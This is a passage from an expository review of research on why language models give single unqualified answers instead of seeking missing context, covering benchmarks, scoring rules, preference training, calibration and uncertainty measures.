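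Developers usually report only a total HealthBench score, which makes it harder to tell how well models seek context. Frontier models do worst on tasks involving health data, not on context-seeking, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), which cites the original HealthBench paper. Ravichandran and colleagues report a separate context score for their own company's medical assistant. On the hardest 1,000 conversations, it scored 0.62 on the criteria about context and 0.73 on accuracy. This is weak evidence because the company tested its own product, and the result may not apply to general chatbots.

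More recent totals have the same limitation. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) picked out the 610 conversations about mental health and tested 20 models on them. The top five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, scored between 0.61 and 0.63 and were statistically tied. Two models with the same total could differ greatly in how often they ask for missing details. Flathers and colleagues also warn that high scores are not evidence that a model is safe for people who need mental health support.

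In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 Americans discuss a question about their own health with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version of it adapted to seek context. In the conversations that participants shared, 90.1% of the ordinary model's first replies contained no question, while 87.7% of the adapted version's first replies included a specific clarifying question.

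Participants rated the adapted version as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which version they would use next time. The adapted version also displayed its questions and answers in separate columns, so the questions alone may not explain the higher ratings. The study did not measure whether participants made better health decisions.

### From judged risk to actual harm

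A low safety score from o3 is a prediction that advice could hurt someone, and a low HealthBench score means a reply did not meet the doctors' criteria. Neither score shows that anyone was injured or lost money.

An experiment that Sayres and colleagues describe comes closer to real use because it measured how well people did with a model's help. The models were very accurate when they received complete medical scenarios. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios and consulted the models themselves, they identified the condition less than half as often as the models had alone, and about as often as people without a model. Sayres and colleagues attribute much of the drop to users' difficulty providing the necessary context. Nobody in the experiment was ill, so it measured missed diagnoses rather than harm.

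In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), doctors in the United States described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. He had read that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors thought this advice was probably meant for another purpose, such as cleaning.

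They could not see his conversation, so nobody knows exactly what he asked or what answer he got. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

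## Why does training favour a single unqualified answer?

Researchers have blamed single, unqualified answers on training and test datasets, benchmark scoring, raters who know nothing about the user, and instructions to be brief. Training two copies of a model that differ only in the suspected cause would give the most convincing evidence. Very few studies have done this, so much of the evidence comes from measurements of datasets and ratings.

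### One stored answer per question

"Who is the richest club in the championship?" is a question from Natural Questions, the collection of Google searches that AmbigQA was built from. It doesn't specify the championship, the year or what "richest" means. The dataset stores an answer anyway, and a model that correctly names the richest club in a different championship gets no credit.

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) estimates how common underspecified questions are in benchmarks. A small model, Qwen3-4B, sorted 3,824 questions from four widely used benchmarks into complete and underspecified ones. It classified 15.9% as underspecified in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% in FRAMES, a test for models that look up information. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did significantly worse on the underspecified questions in every benchmark.

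The lower percentage, for TriviaQA, is unreliable. On 150 questions with expert-checked labels, the classifier was right 77% of the time. If it mislabelled 23% of complete questions, it would flag 23% of a benchmark that contained no underspecified questions. It flagged less than that in TriviaQA, so its false-alarm rate on quiz questions must be lower, but nobody knows how much lower, and the true figure for TriviaQA could be close to zero. The 53.4% for FRAMES is harder to attribute to classifier error.

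The researchers then had models rewrite the underspecified questions to include the missing details. GPT-4o's score on the HotpotQA benchmark, which measures word overlap with the stored answers, rose from 34.6% to 56.7%. Gemini's score on FRAMES rose from 37.1% to 57.5%. Only TriviaQA showed no consistent gain. So in many cases the models could give the stored answer once the question was clear. However, Huang and colleagues call the gains an upper bound, because the rewriting models had access to the stored answers and may have revealed them in some of the new questions.

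A simple calculation shows how storing one answer could affect training. Suppose that 60 of 100 people answer "yes" when asked whether 12 °C is cold, and that a dataset keeps only the majority answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss, where

loss = −log p(stored answer)

The loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 1. If the dataset kept all 100 answers, the average loss would be lowest at a probability of 0.6. Training towards a probability of 1 may help explain why LXMERT was so sure about pictures people disagreed about. But even the fuller dataset would not teach a model to ask where someone lives, because every answer in it is "yes" or "no".

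This explanation is still conjecture for today's chat models. Huang and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any on the questions. Chat models also learn from much other text, including long answers that cover several cases.

Incomplete questions are common in tests of longer replies too. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o categorise 3,580 queries from five benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the replies of competing models. It labelled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, and a query could have more than one label. Open-ended queries include requests that many different replies could satisfy, such as summarising recent research, so the 18% is a better measure of how often a query lacked a necessary detail.

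Benchmarks may also favour a particular country. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched the questions, passages and answers in 11 text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that followed either American or other conventions. American forms ranged from 62.4% of the matches in MedQA, a medical test, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. With spelling excluded, they were still the majority in eight of the 11.

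The conventions appear much more often in some tests than in others, which those percentages don't show. Only 7.6% of TruthfulQA items contained any of the forms, compared with 78.1% of items in DROP, a reading test.

Nayeem and Rafiei also checked whether a model could lose marks for using another convention. They took answers that matched the ones stored in DROP and changed only the spelling or the format of a date or time. DROP's exact-match scorer accepted all the original answers but only a third of the changed ones. The 95% confidence interval for this decrease runs from 36 to 92 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. TruthfulQA's scorers penalised such changes much less. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU avoid the problem because they mostly score the letter of the chosen option.

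The audit describes what the benchmarks contain and how two of them treat valid alternatives. It doesn't show that developers made their models more American by trying to do well on these tests. That is plausible, but the training text is already so American that it would be hard to separate the two influences.

### What a guess is worth

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, tries to explain why models state plausible falsehoods instead of admitting that they don't know. It compares the models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer scores nothing.

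Suppose a model is 70% sure of an answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and both errors and abstentions earn 0, the expected score for guessing is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

"I don't know" scores 0, so the model should guess. It should also guess if it is only 1% sure. Now suppose that each error costs 3 points. The expected score becomes

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

and abstaining is better. In general, if an error costs L points, guessing pays when the probability of being right exceeds L / (1 + L), which is the rule from the example of the nut-free biscuits with W set to 1.

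| Points lost for an error | Confidence at which guessing pays | Expected score for a guess at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any above 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −0.2 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −2.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model scores each reply from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, an abstention might get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors might get 5 or 6. A clarifying question scores no higher than "I don't know" under most of these schemes, because it doesn't contain the expected answer.

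*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini is better by accuracy alone, but if each error subtracted a point, it would average −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

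The researchers also tested a simple remedy for guessing on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models also lost accuracy but scored higher with the penalty. When the question stated how errors would count, the remedy raised every model's score, even with no penalty, in which case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

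This is experimental evidence that a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to reject a remedy that works. It does not show that scoring made the models guess in the first place. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence developers' choices of data and training methods. This is very likely true, but they did not measure how much that influence changes a model's behaviour. Su and Cardie's suggestion that rewards for direct answers discourage clarifying questions is also untested.

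### When the model knows every possible answer

The argument about guessing concerns questions whose answer the model may not know, but when a question is incomplete, the model may know the answer for every possible asker. Kalai and colleagues recognise this limit, giving the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a reply about mobile phones. Their definition of an error excludes such cases because it depends only on the words of the question and the reply.

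Part of the argument also applies to these cases if uncertainty about who is asking is treated as uncertainty about which answer will get the mark. In the earlier example about the drinking age, "18" was right for at least half the people asking in English. Answering "18" would therefore earn at least 0.5 points on average, while asking where the user lives would earn none. In a real benchmark, the mark would depend on which country the question's author had in mind, and the audit by Nayeem and Rafiei suggests that the United States would often be a good guess.

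Adding a penalty for wrong answers does not solve this version of the problem. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and "18" is right half the time, guessing has an expected score of −1, so "I don't know" scores better. But the model has learned that the drinking age is 21 in the United States and 18 in Britain. The most useful reply is a conditional answer, and a scheme with only three categories (correct, incorrect and abstained) has no obvious place for it. One grader might accept it because it contains the stored answer, and another might reject it for not committing to one.

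The scoring argument also doesn't explain why models so rarely state their assumptions. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, fewer than 6% of attempted answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or noted the missing information. But "In the US, it's 21" would normally earn the same mark as "21", so accuracy scoring at most fails to encourage models to state assumptions.

Kalai and colleagues also have an explanation for errors that arise in pretraining, but it fits these cases even less well. They prove that a model whose probabilities match its training data will tend to make mistakes about arbitrary facts that appear only once in that data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, for example, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But drinking ages and emergency numbers appear many times, so a model that gives an Australian the American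 emergency number has probably learned the Australian one too.

When the researchers asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?", without any context, each gave a different wrong expansion. A person who had never seen the abbreviation would probably have asked where it came from. The scoring argument applies well here, since the chatbots apparently didn't know any correct answer and would have scored no worse on an ordinary benchmark by inventing one than by admitting that.

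### Raters who don't know the asker

A rater who compares two replies to "Is coffee good for you?" usually knows nothing about the user's health. Malaviya and colleagues tested what happens when raters have that information.

The researchers began with 1,881 benchmark queries that three language models all labelled as needing more context. The models generated follow-up questions with several possible answers, and the researchers chose a consistent set of answers to represent one user. For a query about coffee, the context might include "Do you have hypertension?" with the answer "Yes". Each query had an average of about nine question-answer pairs. When 251 people checked a sample, they judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

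Raters then compared replies from two models at a time, in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the raters had the context. In the second, only the raters had it, and in the third, both did. People judged replies to 100 queries for each pair of models in each setting, and panels of five AI models judged the full set. The table shows how often GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each won. The remaining comparisons were ties.

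| Who had the context | Human raters: GPT-4o | Human raters: Gemini | AI raters: GPT-4o | AI raters: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Raters only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Raters and models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

Overall, GPT-4o went from losing to winning once both the models and the raters had the context. The most relevant comparison here is between the first two rows, where the models wrote without context and only the raters' knowledge differed. This made almost no difference among the human raters, and the winner stayed the same for the other two pairs of models as well. Among the AI raters, the winner changed in all three pairs, although one had been nearly tied.

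The human result could be due to sample size, since 100 queries are too few to detect a modest shift. People may also have paid less attention than the AI raters did to whether each reply suited the user. Either way, the evidence that not knowing the user distorts ratings is much stronger for AI raters than for people. This still matters for training because many developers use AI raters.

When only the raters had context, agreement among AI raters rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among human raters rose by 3 to 5 points, which could be due to chance. Raters with context also cited style, tone or length less often when justifying their choices, by about 5 to 7 points.

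Malaviya and colleagues used the same approach to study which users a model's default replies suit. They collected GPT-4o's replies to queries without context and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant each would be to different kinds of people. The replies seemed to suit people from Western cultures, people with higher incomes, and young and middle-aged adults better than others. They also seemed to suit people with a basic understanding of the subject better than experts. In a small check, Gemini's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the income result is the least reliable of the three. The researchers describe this as a possible bias that needs more human ratings to confirm.

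These experiments show that context can change ratings. Malaviya and colleagues did not train models on the two sets of ratings, so any effect on a trained model's answers is conjecture.

### How training treats disagreement

Raters who imagine different users may prefer different replies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of replies. Even excluding cases with only slight preferences, raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, an underspecified request was a cause about a fifth of the time, and different tastes in length were a cause roughly twice as often.

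In one common method, developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each reply a score r. The scores are related to the raters' preferences by

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Imagine that 60% of raters prefer "Yes" to "No" as a reply to "Is it cold?", because they live somewhere hot. The scores that fit this split differ by only 0.41. Developers then train the chat model to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from the model they started with. In theory, the best balance multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by

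e^((r_yes − r_no) / β)

If the two replies were equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to about 58, and the trained model replies "Yes" 98% of the time. The raters were split 60 to 40, but the model is almost unanimous. (The numbers are invented, and real training never reaches the theoretical optimum exactly.)

Many developers keep only the majority vote, so the score may not reflect how close the vote was. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often favoured one reply almost as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. On a five-point scale, one model predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between replies when raters agreed, 1.22 when they were divided and 0.86 when most considered the replies tied. Reward models trained on every individual vote also failed to distinguish agreement from disagreement reliably.

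This would explain why a model favours one of two unqualified answers, but not why it avoids a conditional one. A reply that covers both hot and cold places might appeal to both groups of raters, and the same training would then make that reply more likely. For preference training to produce unqualified answers, raters or reward models must also undervalue replies that qualify the answer or ask a question. Zhang and colleagues found examples of this in a benchmark where an AI judge marked models down for asking the user to clarify an underspecified request.

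Human ratings may also contain less information than developers assume. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often form an opinion on the spot and interpret the same question in different ways. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority judgement on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This finding may not hold for everyday questions about the weather or the law.

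### Short replies

Pressure for brevity does not seem to come mainly from raters. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human comparisons, length should normally not affect the ranking directly, though raters may use it to break a tie, and they should penalise an answer that is too short to include important information. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which raters tended to favour longer replies overall.

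Instructions from users and developers are a more likely source of single, unqualified answers. Researchers can test the effect of an instruction by asking the same model the same question with and without it. In Wang and Suresh's test, an instruction to give only one answer nearly eliminated comparisons between countries, which is unsurprising because it left little room for them.

*It Depends* (2025) tested how models handle references that could apply to more than one thing, and compared ordinary requests with requests for simple language. Qwen3-32B handled 62.4% of the references correctly when given ordinary requests, but only 22.1% when asked for simple language. A clarifying question can also be in simple language, such as "Which one do you mean?", so the models may have treated a request for simple wording as a request for a simple answer.

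A commercial app's hidden instructions could have the same effect on people who never asked for short or simple replies. The developer of a voice assistant, for example, has good reason to keep its answers brief. But these experiments did not isolate the effect of such instructions, so we can only guess how much they contribute.

### The same model before and after preference training

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) comes closest to testing preference training directly. The researchers followed versions of a Mistral model through instruction tuning and then preference training. At each stage, they had the model continue existing conversations and measured how well its use of "grounding acts" matched people's. Grounding acts are the things people do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking clarifying or follow-up questions.

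Instruction tuning had no detectable effect. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The longer DPO training lasted, the less the model's use of grounding acts resembled people's (average correlation −0.79). With PPO, another training method, the model also used grounding acts 7.0% less often on average.

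This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated models, because the researchers changed the training and observed the result. But the models date from 2023, and the measure covers more than requests for missing information. The study also can't show which feature of the preference data was responsible. One possible explanation, given in *STaR-GATE* (2024), is that preference training usually judges one reply at a time. A clarifying question looks unhelpful on its own, because its benefit comes only after the user has answered.

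In LocQA, instruction-tuned models tended to list more answers than base models, which complicates the claim that training favours a single answer. The study did not isolate the effect of preference training, and listing answers for several countries is different from asking which country the user lives in. Further training could therefore make models both more likely to list several answers and less likely to ask that question.

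*It Depends* shows that DPO can also make a model less likely to give a single answer. Before DPO, the model tried to answer in 91.8% of the ordinary conversations and 96.4% of those that asked for simple language. After DPO with examples suited to ambiguous references, its most common response was a clarifying question, though requests for simple language still made it less likely to ask. Preference training therefore doesn't by itself force a model to give a single answer. The result depends heavily on which replies the training pairs present as better.

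## Would better calibration solve the problem?

If training makes models too sure of their answers, an obvious remedy is to make their confidence match how often they are right. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence α, a share α are correct:

P(answer is correct | confidence = α) = α, for every α

When a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence, about 700 of them are right. Researchers often summarise departures from this ideal as the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To calculate it, they sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

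Suppose 1,000 people ask whether 12 °C is cold, and the right answer is "yes" for 700 and "no" for the other 300. A model that replies "Yes, 70% confident" to everyone has a calibration error of zero. But it gives the wrong answer to 300 people, who can't tell from the 70% that they are the exceptions. A model given each person's home location could answer all 1,000 correctly with full confidence, and its calibration error would also be zero.

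Other measures do distinguish these models. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model that knows nothing about the askers scores

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

and the better informed model scores 0, which is perfect. If a model has to say the same thing to everyone, 0.21 is the best it can do, because any confidence other than 70% scores worse. To improve, it needs information about the asker.

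Calibration also depends on which answers count as correct. In one test, *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang et al., 2023) accepted an answer if it was right under any listed interpretation of the question. By that rule, "yes" and "no" are both correct at 12 °C, so a calibrated model should be 100% confident in either. A stricter version accepted only the answer to the interpretation closest to the one the model had written down. Under either rule, an answer can count as correct even if it doesn't suit the person asking.

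### Doubt about the question and doubt about the answer

Cole and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is clear. For a question q, an answer a and possible meanings d,

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q), summed over every d

A model's uncertainty about the answer a can come from the question having several plausible meanings, from uncertainty about the answer under the most likely meaning, or from both. The formula also fits "Is it cold?" if d stands for the asker's circumstances instead of a meaning of the question.

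Entropy makes it possible to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The entropy of an answer Y, in bits, is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. If C is the missing context, then

H(Y) = H(Y|C) + I(Y;C)

H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning the context. I(Y;C), the mutual information, is the average amount that learning the context removes.

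If half the people asking "Is it cold?" on a 12 °C day in January live in Singapore and half in Tromsø, the model should give "yes" a probability of 50% before it asks where a person lives. That is one bit of uncertainty, and asking removes all of it because the answer is certain once the model knows the location.

If someone asks whether it rained in Tromsø on 7 March 1911, and the model assigns equal probability to yes and no, the uncertainty is again one bit. But resolving it requires a weather archive, not more information about the user.

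| Question | Total uncertainty | Removed by asking the user | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it cold? (half in Singapore, half in Tromsø) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Did it rain in Tromsø that day? | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Is it cold? (60% of askers with a 96% chance of "yes", 40% with a 6% chance) | 0.97 bits | 0.69 bits | 0.28 bits |

The last row is the mixture of askers from the discussion of greedy decoding. A calibrated model would report 50% confidence in both of the first two cases, although it should ask the user a question in one and run a search in the other.

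The remaining uncertainty can have different causes. If people in Tromsø disagree evenly about whether an ordinary July day is cold, H(Y|C) is one bit, as it is for the rain, but checking an archive won't settle the question. Entropy also doesn't measure the consequences of being wrong. The host who is 98% sure that some biscuits are nut-free has 0.14 bits of uncertainty, whether or not the guest has an allergy.

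Many papers call uncertainty "epistemic" when it comes from a model's lack of knowledge and "aleatoric" when it would remain however much the model learned. They often describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, but when it comes from an incomplete question, the user can often remove it with a single sentence.

### Measuring uncertainty from repeated answers

Semantic entropy is a common way to estimate a model's uncertainty. A program has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and groups the answers by meaning. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" go in the same group. The program calculates the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and one bit if they split evenly between two meanings.

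Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. This works well when a question has one right answer, because a model that keeps changing its answer probably doesn't know it. But "Who played Annie?" could refer to any of three films. A model that knows all three casts might name each actress a third of the time, for a semantic entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A model that knows none of them might guess equally often among three names and get the same score.

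Semantic entropy can also fail in the other direction. It is zero for a model that always assumes the 1982 film. GPT-4.1 behaved much like this in the test about December, and sampling its answers again would not have revealed the missing year. *Position*, a paper that likens most uncertainty methods to clustering, similarly criticizes them for measuring whether a model's answers agree with one another and missing errors that the model repeats consistently.

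The first tests on ambiguous questions, from 2023, showed some of these difficulties. Cole and colleagues tested PaLM, a Google model, on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and clear ones from Natural Questions. They compared two measures of the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to the text of its answer and the share of ten sampled answers that matched its most likely answer.

| Measure of confidence | Calibration error, clear questions | Calibration error, AmbigQA |
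|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.141 | 0.316 |
| Repetition in ten samples | 0.103 | 0.120 |

Counting repetitions held up much better, though part of the difference may be because the model also wrote out an interpretation of each AmbigQA question, and longer text tends to have a lower probability. But good calibration did not mean the model could recognise an ambiguous question. The best method classified questions as ambiguous or clear with 58% accuracy, while always guessing "ambiguous" would have scored 53%.

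In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate I(Y;C) directly. For a question such as "Who is the president of this country?", a model writes several clarifications, for example that "this country" means the United States. It then answers each clarified question several times. If the answers differ between clarifications but are consistent within each one, the uncertainty comes mostly from the question. If the answers vary even after clarification, the researchers attribute the remaining uncertainty mainly to the model's lack of knowledge.

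They measured how often a method gave a randomly chosen ambiguous question a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On 200 AmbigQA questions, their method did so 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for semantic entropy. The figure rose to 89.8% when they replaced the model's clarifications with the correct ones from the dataset, which means that much of the difficulty was in generating the right interpretations.

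### Newer tests on questions with several answers

Semantic entropy and similar methods do badly when a question has several right answers, as Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, showed both mathematically and in experiments. They compare a model's answer probabilities, p, with a "true" distribution, p*, using

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*) is the entropy of the right answers. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

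When there is only one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the second term is −log p(right answer). A model that spreads its probability over many answers can't give the right one a high probability, so high entropy is a reliable sign of error. This no longer holds when several answers are right. A model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* can correctly say Elsa or Anna. Tomov and colleagues set p* at 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna, based on how often Wikipedia mentions each. A model with exactly those probabilities has an entropy of 0.91 bits and an error of zero. A model that says "Elsa" 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits but an error of about 1.29 bits.

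They also prove that no formula using only the model's probabilities, p, can distinguish ignorance from multiple right answers. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. If both are right and equally common, the model's error is zero. If only one is right, its error is −log₂ 0.5, or one bit. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score calculated from them alone must be the same too.

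The researchers tested six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how well each method ranked questions by the size of the model's error, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | Questions with several right answers (MAQA*) | Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
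| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe of internal activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

A probe is a simple predictor trained on a model's internal activations. The probes did somewhat better than the other methods on MAQA*, but still not well.

These results apply only partly to incomplete questions, because Tomov and colleagues deliberately studied cases that a clarifying question can't resolve, such as which of several medicines to take for type 2 diabetes. Their definition of error is also debatable. A model that always says "Elsa" has answered correctly, and few users would want it to say "Anna" a third of the time to match the frequencies in Wikipedia.

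An earlier study, *MAQA* (2024), found that uncertainty methods lost less accuracy on ambiguous questions than on questions with several right answers. It suggests that each ambiguous question still calls for a single answer. The finding is encouraging for catching factual errors, but a model that picks one interpretation without mentioning it could produce the same result.

Comparing interpretations instead of answers might catch more of these cases. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) had models write clarifications, group those with the same meaning and, in one version, estimate how likely each group was. They measured ambiguity by the entropy of the groups, without having the models answer the question. They tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.2 90B on AmbigQA, questions about pictures, and requests to search a database.

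On average, their method ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers. It also needed only a twenty-sixth to a quarter as much generated text. But on AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Hou and colleagues' approach did slightly better, at 72.0% to 71.5%. Hou and colleagues had reported almost the same score for much older models, though the tests were not identical.

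Nahum and colleagues argue that a model's answers can hide ambiguity in a question. A model that knows only the American ten-dollar bill may name Alexander Hamilton for the Canadian and Australian ones too, so the question of whose face is on the bill will appear to have one answer. Answers can also exaggerate ambiguity, because models sometimes respond differently to two clarifications with the same meaning.

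But different interpretations don't always require different answers. At −30 °C, people asking "Is it cold?" differ in where they live and what they plan to do, so a count of interpretations could be high. Since practically all of them should get the answer "yes", I(Y;C) is close to zero and a clarifying question is unnecessary. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but point out that an unresolved interpretation may matter later in a conversation. Someone who asks for the tallest building in the world may get the same answer whether she means the highest tip or the highest occupied floor, and which she meant may become clear only from her next question.

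Differences between the answers are therefore the better guide to whether the model should ask a clarifying question, provided it can answer each version correctly. It would also help to know which words make a question ambiguous. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) presents a method meant to attribute uncertainty to parts of the input. Across several models, the method's scores tended to be higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones.

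### Training confidence to match human disagreement

Another approach is to teach models how much people disagree. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) did this for judgements about whether a text was sarcastic, positive or offensive. Its datasets kept each annotator's label instead of only the majority vote. If three of five annotators called a post offensive, the ideal output was "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6.

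The researchers trained the model in two stages. They first used examples that contained a label, an explanation and a confidence score. The explanations also covered why people might disagree, and the researchers gave them more weight in training when annotators had disagreed. In the second stage, the model generated several outputs for each text, and the researchers rewarded better explanations and a smaller gap between the model's confidence and the annotators' split. For the offensive post, a confidence of 0.9 would differ from the human share by 0.3 and receive a calibration reward of 0.7 out of 1.

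On the sarcasm test, the average gap for Qwen3 8B was 0.216 after ordinary training on majority labels and 0.146 after the new training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps were 0.313 and 0.126. Accuracy rose slightly for both models. Most of the improvement came from adding explanations and confidence scores to ordinary training, which alone reduced the gaps to 0.158 for Qwen and 0.134 for Llama.

This method could change the answer to "Is it cold?" from an unjustified "yes, certainly" to "yes, 70%". That would be more honest, and users would learn that people disagree. However, a borderline case and a mix of annotators from different climates can produce the same 70%.

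The 70% would also describe the annotators, who may differ from the people using the model. The datasets had between three and six annotators per text. If 70% of the public would call a day cold, the share among five random people will typically differ from that by about 20 percentage points. Training on thousands of examples can average out much of that error, but it can't correct the bias from, say, using only annotators who live in Singapore.

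### Does a less precise answer help?

A model can also respond to uncertainty by giving less detail. If it has seen several dates for Albert Einstein's birth, all in 1879, it can answer "1879". This tells the user more than "I don't know" and, unlike "probably 10 March 1879", shows which part of the date is uncertain. Hedges were also a poor indicator of missing information in the test by Sadi and colleagues.

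Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four models to give less precise answers when they were less confident. For questions about when and where famous people were born or died, they sampled 20 answers from each model and found the most precise value that at least 16 of them supported. They then trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if the answers had too little in common. They also used questions on other subjects, with answers at several levels of detail.

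Their scoring gives 0 for no answer, −1 for a wrong one and up to 1 for a correct one, depending on its precision. For dates, with a range of 1,000 years as the starting point, the score for a correct answer is

log(1,000 / years left uncertain) / log(1,000 / (1/365))

A correct day scores 1, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct century 0.18. A model that is certain of the year should therefore add the day only if it is more than 77% sure of the day. The best response depends on the scoring rule, as it does with the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues discuss.

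The table shows average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. For the last column, the researchers shortened the original model's answers to one fixed level of detail, such as the year, and used the level that scored best on the test.

| Model | Before training | After training | Best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
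| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 |

Training helped all four models with dates, but Gemma, the largest, would have done better by simply giving the year. Its score for places fell slightly, from 19.2 to 16.5. On new kinds of question, all four models were more likely to give a less precise answer when their original confidence had been low, which suggests that they had learned something general. But Gemma also replaced many refusals with wrong answers.

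This strategy suits uncertain facts because the candidate answers often share something useful, as the dates in 1879 do. When the asker's circumstances are unknown, the possible answers may share very little. The emergency numbers 911, 999 and 000 all have three digits, but knowing that doesn't help someone call an ambulance. "Between 18 and 21" covers the drinking age in both Britain and the United States, but a 19-year-old given that answer still doesn't know whether she can order a beer.

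A less precise answer can help when one course of action suits everybody. The usual deadline for filing a tax return is 15 April in the United States and 30 April in Canada, so advice to file before the middle of April is safe for both. "Bring a jacket" may suit most people on a 12 °C day, although it won't help the gardener protect tomatoes.

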